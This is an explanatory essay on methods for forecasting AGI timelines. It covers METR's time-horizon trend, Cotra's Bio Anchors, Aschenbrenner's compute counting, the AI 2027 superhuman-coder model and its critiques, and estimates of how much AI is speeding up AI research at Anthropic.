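METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR's test resembles what companies train for, which helps in forecasting software progress because companies have strong reasons to continue that training. But AGI has to match people at nearly all cognitive work, so the slowest fields matter more to an AGI forecast, and METR's graph doesn't include them.

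The pace could also drop within software. Companies increased their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly from a low starting point, and some forecasters expect slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget. The 2026 measurements don't show a slowdown yet.

### Whether the graph supported AGI before 2030

Soon after METR published the graph in 2025, many readers took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Steve Newman objected in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. He used AGI to mean AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote ones. He thought the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

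In a 2025 post, Cole Wyeth similarly argued that the plot did not support AGI before 2030, and that a faster projection added an unstated assumption. Doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach only about two working months at the end of 2029. Even then, the AI would succeed at such tasks half the time, and METR would have shown this only for software.

If the horizon doubled every four months, it would exceed eleven working years by the same date, which makes AGI before 2030 look much more plausible. But in early 2025, the evidence for that pace came from about a year of models. Using it meant assuming that the recent speedup would last almost five more years. The data couldn't establish this, and Kwa and colleagues had themselves warned that extrapolating from the 2024 models "would not be robust".

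In 2026 Wyeth added that he seemed to have been wrong, and he was wrong about the pace. Growth has stayed near the faster rate for 21 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the seven-month line now looks like an average of a slower period and a faster one. A constant error in the human times can't explain the miss, because it would have raised the starting point in 2025 by the same factor. Newman's reading of the study as evidence against aggressive forecasts is also much weaker now, since it depended on the slower line.

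The faster projection depended on an assumption beyond what the 2025 graph showed, and that assumption has held so far. Someone who gave the fast and slow lines equal odds in early 2025 should now strongly favor the fast one, though the graph gave no grounds for choosing between them at the time. The forecast to 2030 still requires the trend to last, but it depends less on the exact pace than before. Going from a 40-hour horizon to one working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes 5.6 doublings, which would finish in the summer of 2028 at 3.6 months each and in early 2030 at seven.

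Wyeth's and Newman's doubts about how much the graph shows about AGI have held up better. Models that finish week-long programming tasks still produced no test of AI that METR's researchers found useful, and Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest that progress on real research tasks has been slower than the progress shown on the graph. AI could reach a time horizon of one working year on well-defined software tasks before 2030 and still be unable to do most other jobs.

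## Choosing the threshold that turns a trend into a date

Someone who expects AI to have a time horizon of one working year by 2030 still has no date for AGI until they decide whether such an AI would be AGI. Every forecast from a trend includes a decision like this. Suppose a quantity, such as the computing power that goes into training AI, has the value C in year t₀ and grows by g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. If AGI arrives when the quantity reaches a threshold X, the date is

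T = t₀ + log₁₀(X/C) / g.

Forecasters can measure the current level C and often the growth rate g. They can't measure the threshold X because nobody has built AGI, so they choose a value by analogy or judgment. If that value is ten times too high, the forecast date is 1/g years too late, which is one year if the quantity grows tenfold a year but more than six years if it doubles every two years. The wait is inversely proportional to g, so if the true rate is twice the assumed one, AGI arrives in half the time.

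### Computing power and the brain

The oldest forecasts of this kind use the human brain as the threshold. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that the brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents both forecasts as examples of a method that never works.

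In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a much more careful estimate in a report known as "Bio Anchors". She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

Moravec asked how fast a computer must run to match a brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford it. She measured computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the six biological comparisons, or anchors, that she used to estimate how much computation was needed.

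| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
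| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a tiny worm. The horizon in the neural network anchors is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. If a model has to finish months of work before anyone can judge the result, training it takes far more compute. Cotra called this horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and the anchors spanned 13 orders of magnitude.

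To work out when a developer could pay for the computation, Cotra extended three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She calculated an 8% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

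Yudkowsky objected that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they presumably also use computation in completely different ways, so comparing the amount of computation they use is just as uninformative.

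Epoch AI describes a more modest way to read the report. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable could be a rough upper limit on when transformative AI arrives. Yudkowsky answered that if new methods will predictably get there sooner, a distribution centered on 2050 is too late to be a best guess.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecast earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years before, she had given 15% by 2036, so she treated the evidence and further thought since then as having a likelihood ratio of about 3. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

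The first reason Cotra listed was a lower threshold. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it could help build the rest. She had also come to doubt that the first transformative models needed to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long and expensive training. Both changes came from rethinking the problem. She also found she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and she noted that AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks.

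### How Bio Anchors fared

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with seeing that growth in computing power would drive progress, and that researchers could measure better algorithms as a multiple of computing power. He thinks the 2050s date is no longer plausible, mainly because the report underestimated the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the roughly 3.6 Cotra had expected.

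Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought progress was unusually easy on a narrow problem with a clear score. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. The unadjusted trend would have given only 1.7 times a year, so her adjustment increased the error. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains.

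The formula for T shows how much the growth rate mattered. The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP. Effective compute takes about 21 years to grow that much if it multiplies by 3.6 each year, and about 11 years if it multiplies by 10.7. Counting from 2020, those rates give 2041 and 2031. Cotra would have had to set the threshold nearly 200,000 times too high to make an equally large error in the date. John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model and got 2030.

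Alexander also found that keeping only the anchor for the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the result. That anchor was near the average of the others. He says it's still hard to tell whether this is a sign that the method works or luck.

The corrected date matches what many forecasters now believe, but this doesn't confirm the threshold, because AGI hasn't arrived. The models of 2026 have covered only part of the distance Cotra laid out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, says the hard part is estimating how much computing power AGI needs. It points out that Kokotajlo, who praised the model, kept its structure but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

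One earlier criticism has held up well. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two parameters, and mentioned algorithmic progress as a weak one. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates. If Cotra had used a wide range for algorithmic progress, she would have given the years before 2030 a probability of more than 8%.

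### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did not use the brain as a benchmark. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He then added up the growth in effective compute between the two models and projected how much more would follow by the end of 2027.

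| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| More efficient algorithms | 1–2 orders of magnitude | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 orders of magnitude | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to an agent that works like a remote colleague |

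Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" to mean removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by letting it reason step by step or use a computer. He didn't measure it in orders of magnitude, but he cited METR tests in which the same underlying version of GPT-4 went from completing 5% of tasks to nearly 40% through extra training and better tools.

The threshold in this argument is "another jump of the same size". Accepting it means agreeing that grade levels are a fair scale for AI, and that a jump from high school leads to expert work, as the jump from preschool led to high school. Aschenbrenner called the comparison with human intelligence flawed but informative. GPT-4 resembled a strong student on exams, but a strong student can also learn a job in a few months. If the exam results overstated GPT-4's general ability, the next jump would start and end lower.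 The trend in computing power would be the same in either case, so it can't show whether they did.

Aschenbrenner also admitted there was a real chance that progress would stall because developers were running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a cleaned-up copy of the public web held about 30 trillion. He expected companies to get around the shortage by having models practice on problems and learn from their failures. He also predicted large gains from letting models think for longer, since GPT-4 could usefully produce only a few hundred words of reasoning at a time. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which learned from practice problems and thought for longer.

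A scorecard published in June 2026, two years after the essay, lists three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. An earlier audit by Nathan Delisle found that effective compute was growing at about the predicted rate, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line. Investment had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections, and models were outperforming college graduates on tests of knowledge work. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade. They were only three to six months behind the best private ones.

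The scorecard left open the central prediction, that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Coding agents were strong, but the author had seen no AI carry out research from start to finish without help. That judgment is six months old, and the prediction has until the end of 2027 to come true. Aschenbrenner predicted the growth rates well, but his threshold hasn't been tested yet.

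### From task length to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, works 30 times as fast, and needs so little computing power that the company could run 30 copies per engineer on 5% of its total.

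Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then estimated what time horizon a superhuman coder would have on METR's tasks. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland chose such a high figure because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and METR's human testers weren't top experts.

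The curve was also uncertain. Both forecasters put 40–45% on a "superexponential" version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier than going from one day to two days, and that the horizon had recently been growing faster than its long-run trend. In this version, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

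The table applies both curves to both thresholds, starting in March 2025. It leaves out the model's smaller adjustments, such as about four extra months to make the AI fast and cheap enough.

| | Threshold of 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Threshold of 10 working years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | Spring 2031 |
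| Each doubling takes 10% less time | August 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by more than two years with steady doubling but by only about eight months on the accelerating curve, so the date depends mostly on the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 from the full model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Their overall forecasts, which included factors outside the model, were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

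### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. On that curve, the total time for n doublings approaches 45 months as n grows, because the formula's 0.9ⁿ term shrinks toward zero. The time horizon becomes infinite by December 2028, whatever the starting value or threshold. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

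The whole curve depends on the 10% figure, and titotal found no data to support it. The model also included no uncertainty range for the figure, although it included ranges for many less important numbers. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements about equally well, but task length became infinite by 2030 on one and reached only a few months on the other. titotal also doubted that further increases in task length get easier to achieve, since an amateur with tutorials can often finish a week-long programming job but a year-long project takes experience.

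The critique pointed out some outright errors in the forecasters' work. Members of the AI Futures Project had shared a graph of the time-horizon trend as a rough picture of the forecast, but the model hadn't produced it. Even the version that the forecasters called exponential grew faster than exponentially once the code added the effect of AI on research, and running that part of the code backwards made progress in 2022 implausibly slow.

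Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and agreed to fix them. They agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but defended including one. They argued that leaving out everything without good data means leaving out some of what matters most, and that theirs was still the best model available. Lifland's revised version had medians of 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, and still gave a roughly 25–40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland put that chance above 10% with no acceleration built into the trend. In December 2025 the group reported another bug, which had made the median about nine months too early, and added a notice that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgment.

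Much of the disagreement is about what such a model is for. One commenter said that if its curve and parameters came from intuition, the forecasters might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Another thought the calculation was useful for checking that the group's broader beliefs didn't contradict known trends. On the second view, the model's 2027 median is a statement of what Lifland and Jurkovic believed, with the reasoning laid out so that others can find mistakes, as titotal did.

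The measurements since then don't settle the argument about the curve. In the model's steady version, the 80% horizon reaches about 5 hours by November 2026, 20 months after the starting point. In its accelerating version, it reaches about 12. The best measured 50% horizon by then was about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is still a quarter of that, as it was for earlier models, it is about 10 hours, which is closer to the accelerating version. But steady doubling every 3.6 months also gives about 12 hours. Accelerating growth and faster steady doubling give similar horizons so far, but they will give very different dates for a horizon of ten working years.

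### Three anchors in place of one

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line a good place to start, in response to the charge that the group just extends straight lines on graphs. In August 2026 the group reduced its reliance on the time horizon and conceded that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. One reader had found that removing the built-in acceleration from the group's December 2025 model moved the arrival of the Automated Coder to 2042, about ten years after Lifland's median at the time.

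The group now combines the time horizon with two other quantities. The one it trusts most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

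Coding uplift is a better quantity to use because the plausible values for its threshold fall within a narrow range. An Automated Coder has to speed up coding enormously by definition, and the group's full model puts the threshold at 32 times instead of 20. But the group is much less certain about the current uplift. METR's trial suggested 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low, while the average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff was 4 times.

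| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder at an uplift of 20 | Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | August 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 | January 2028 |

Changing the threshold moves the date by three or four months, while changing the starting value moves it by about 20 months. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because one model in the period was unusually strong, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five out of respect for colleagues' judgment. Constant exaggeration by staff wouldn't distort this rate much, but growing exaggeration would, and we can't tell from the survey which it is.

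The other new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they guess a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is much easier to measure accurately than uplift. But it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company gives to customers, and the threshold is a guess about a company that doesn't exist yet.

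Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement would be strong evidence if the methods were independent, but one person chose all the parameters and one model of AI development links the methods. The group acknowledged that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. Its members tried not to look at results before choosing the parameters, but Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift calculation.

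### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland's preferred method in 2025 was a fuller version of the argument given to Sotala. It treated the threshold as a list of requirements, starting with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench and adding the time needed for each ability that RE-Bench doesn't test.

Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at a score of 1.5, about the level of the best people on each task. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. The logistic curve they fitted, with a ceiling of around 2, reaches 1.5 in 2026. They then listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months it would take to close each one at the 2024 rate of progress.

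| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people a month, at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
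| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums of the median gaps are somewhat shorter than the median total, because each gap could turn out far longer than its median but can't be shorter than zero. The model also allowed for AI speeding up the later stages. With this method, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, later revised to 2030. Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

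Listing the gaps separately shows where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch's estimate for working without clear goals or tests was six times Jurkovic's, and this is also one of the gaps with the least data. Lifland and Jurkovic could use trends to estimate the time horizon and cost gaps, but they estimated the others much less rigorously.

One reply to Lifland's argument gave a reason why estimating progress on the gaps from the speed of progress on benchmarks might produce dates that are systematically too early. AI companies train for whatever they can measure, so the gaps consist of the abilities that are hardest to measure and train. The commenter, who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work, said that it beat him on coding tests but couldn't do his job for a day, or probably even an hour. He expected companies to begin serious work on the missing abilities only around 2027 or 2028, after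 scaling had failed to provide them.

Another commenter objected that RE-Bench tasks don't involve inventing new approaches to AI. If AGI needs such inventions, automating the engineering would leave the harder part to people. Lifland replied that the argument allows for AGI needing new ideas, but agreed that it is weaker if most important progress comes from them.

Developments since then support parts of both sides. AI has quickly crossed the gap for long projects, at least on software tasks that a program can check. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the time horizon at 90% success is hours or days, not months, even on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It also warns that the figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The AI Futures Project no longer uses the method as one of its anchors. titotal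 had shown that the forecasts for RE-Bench didn't fit with those for the time horizon, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should perhaps have left RE-Bench out.

### When one missing ability sets the date

All these methods would give dates that are too early if AGI needs an ability that doesn't emerge as the measured trend continues. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that researchers doubted any argument based on computing power alone. It is weaker evidence of long timelines, because companies also develop new methods, such as the training method that led to reasoning models, and a respondent could think scaling insufficient but expect the missing ideas soon.

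If AGI requires several abilities, it arrives only when the last one is ready. Suppose seven abilities each have a 90% chance of being ready by a given date. The chance that all seven are ready is 48% (0.9⁷) if they are independent and 90% if they all depend on the same progress. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps were positively correlated, which is reasonable if general improvements in AI help close most of them. People with long timelines tend to expect at least one ability to be largely independent of the others.

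Self-driving cars are the usual example of a technology whose final improvements take a long time. In 2005 a Stanford University car drove itself across 132 miles of desert to win a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2012 Google's cofounder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in 2020, at first only in part of the Phoenix area. Most of those fifteen years went into handling rare situations. American drivers cause only about one death per 100 million miles, so a car that handles nearly every mile well can still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

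METR's success curve gives a rough estimate of how long such reliability would take to reach. With the curve's usual steepness, a model's 99% horizon is 1/99 of its 50% horizon, or 6.6 doublings behind. Its 99.9% horizon is ten doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, 99% reliability arrives two years after 50% reliability on tasks of the same length, and each further nine takes about another year. This assumes that the curve still holds at success rates that METR hasn't tested. The estimate may be too optimistic, because GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks of a given length, which suggests that it lacked particular abilities and wasn't just making occasional mistakes.

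The comparison with cars is weaker for work that someone can check before using it. A program that fails its tests wastes some computing time, while a car that fails may kill someone. A forecaster who sets the threshold at automating AI research can therefore accept much lower reliability than one who means AI that can replace doctors or lawyers without supervision. If AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, it must do both kinds, so its date depends more on how long the final gains in reliability take.

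### Why computing power can't keep growing at this rate

Aschenbrenner once doubted short timelines because it seemed unreasonable to put so much probability on one decade. He answers this doubt in a section titled "It's this decade or bust". Computing power has grown about five times as fast as Moore's law, mainly because companies have spent far more money each year, which they can't keep doing for long.

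He thought that a cluster of chips costing $100 billion or more was plausible by the end of 2027. If computing power keeps growing by half an order of magnitude a year and its price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, spending on the largest cluster would have to grow about 2.4 times a year. It would pass $1 trillion in the summer of 2030 and $10 trillion, about a third of annual US output, in 2033. This growth must therefore slow around the early 2030s unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

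The effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster's uncertainty about the threshold is spread. Suppose someone gives each of the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute a 10% chance of containing the threshold. Computing power and algorithms together now add about one order of magnitude a year. If spending levels off at the end of 2030, computing power grows only as fast as its price falls, which is 0.12 orders of magnitude a year.

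| | Orders of magnitude, 2027–2030 | Chance of AGI, 2027–2030 | Orders of magnitude, 2031–2034 | Chance of AGI, 2031–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 | 40% | 4 | 40% |
| Spending levels off | 4 | 40% | 2.5 | 25% |
| Spending levels off and algorithms improve half as fast | 4 | 40% | 1.5 | 15% |

The slowdown leaves the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40% and makes AGI less likely only in the years after that. This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner's initial doubt, because the yearly chance of AGI could be highest in this decade, but it doesn't show that AGI will arrive by the decade's end. Someone who thinks the threshold is probably twenty orders of magnitude away should conclude from the same argument that AGI will take much longer than the present trend suggests.

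The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. Cotra's model assumed that the rapid growth in spending would slow after 2025, but in 2026 investment was exceeding even Aschenbrenner's projections. A shortage of electricity, chips or investors' money could end the growth before 2030, while large revenues from AI could fund it for several more years. Better algorithms could also keep effective compute growing if AI systems take over much of the work of finding them.

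## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

Many people who expect AGI soon think that AI's work on its own development will more than offset a slowdown in spending, and that progress will be faster than every trend fitted to past data. They argue that AI does a growing share of AI research, that this speeds up progress, and that each speedup is large enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further discoveries. In some economic models, years of progress at the current rate could then take months, as METR noted in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

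If discoveries get harder too quickly, the argument supports only a one-time increase in the pace of progress. A company whose pace doubles once and then stays constant reaches every later milestone in half the time, but it doesn't keep accelerating. The existing trend already includes the help that AI has given so far, so only further help is a reason to expect progress faster than the trend. Assuming a speedup in order to project a steeper trend provides no evidence for the speedup, which was Wyeth's objection to the steep time-horizon projections.

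### Whether each gain pays for the next

Imagine a company whose AI systems do all of its research. Let A be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much AI research it gets out of a given set of computers, and let S be all the research it has done so far. Suppose that A doubles r times whenever S doubles:

A ∝ S^r

Doubling A lets the same computers do research twice as fast. But researchers find the easy improvements early, so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes

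2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for five doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2 years 10 months |
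| 1.25 | 0.87 | 3 years 10 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7 years 3 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 years |

Above 1, progress accelerates until something outside the formula stops it. Below 1, progress continues but the boost fades.

The formula leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that the pace of AI research is roughly proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, which Kwa uses in the estimate below. Doubling the labor without adding computing power then multiplies the pace by only 1.46, and r has to exceed about 1.8 for progress to keep accelerating. But Kwa notes that computing power is now tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies research input by 1.6 a year without any help from AI systems doing research. Progress can stay fast even with a low r while companies can afford that growth,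 so the value of r matters most once they no longer can.

History doesn't give a clean estimate of r, because AI companies have been adding staff, computing power and AI assistance all at once.

### Bottlenecks

AI may also speed up some parts of research and not others. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. The project then takes 28 hours, 8 for the faster work and 20 for the rest, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it would go only five times faster unless the rest of the work also sped up.

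This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In practice, researchers can do more of whatever has become faster, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of carefully planning one. Economists often model this flexibility with the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the same tenfold speedup on 80% of the work multiplies output by 10^0.8, or about 6.3. A large part of the disagreement about feedback is over whether AI research is closer to the rigid case or the flexible one.

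Kwa found some evidence on this in how much code Anthropic's staff produce. If researchers spent half of their time coding before AI, and code were useless without a matching amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double their output of code, because they would have only twice as much time for the other work. But the staff's output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, which is impossible under these assumptions unless much of the code is padding.

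### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's July 2026 estimate uses the increase in code to work out the uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. In the Cobb-Douglas model, if code output rises by a factor M and coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time, then

uplift = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83. Kwa then varied σ, which measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. At a low σ the two are needed together, and at a high σ more of one can make up for less of the other.

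| σ | Speedup in coding needed to explain the eightfold output | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because the eightfold increase in code already limits the possible combinations of how much faster coding is and how easily code can replace other work. If coding were 23 times faster and code could easily replace other work, researchers would have written far more than eight times as much code.

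The uplift is lower if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code. When Kwa gave important code a much smaller speedup, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, a rough central figure for that range, gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa answers that AI was already writing most of the company's code when output was only 2.5 times the old level, so longer code can't explain much of the later rise to eight. Researchers may also be producing programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, partly for fun.

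Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes AI research as a whole about 1.7 times faster, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had sped up the company's overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two. But Kwa's estimate depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly and on the guess that coding used to take half of it. If coding took a third, the eightfold increase would imply an uplift of only 2.

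### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up a whole company. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its employees. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

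METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

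METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This matches Kwa's estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwa's data come from the spring, while METR's conclusion describes October, and both depend on information from Anthropic.

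The 80% is also the least certain number in the assessment. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, reproduces Anthropic's explanation of the most striking jump of the following spring, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". If Anthropic and METR are both right, AI's contribution must have grown very quickly between the spring and October.

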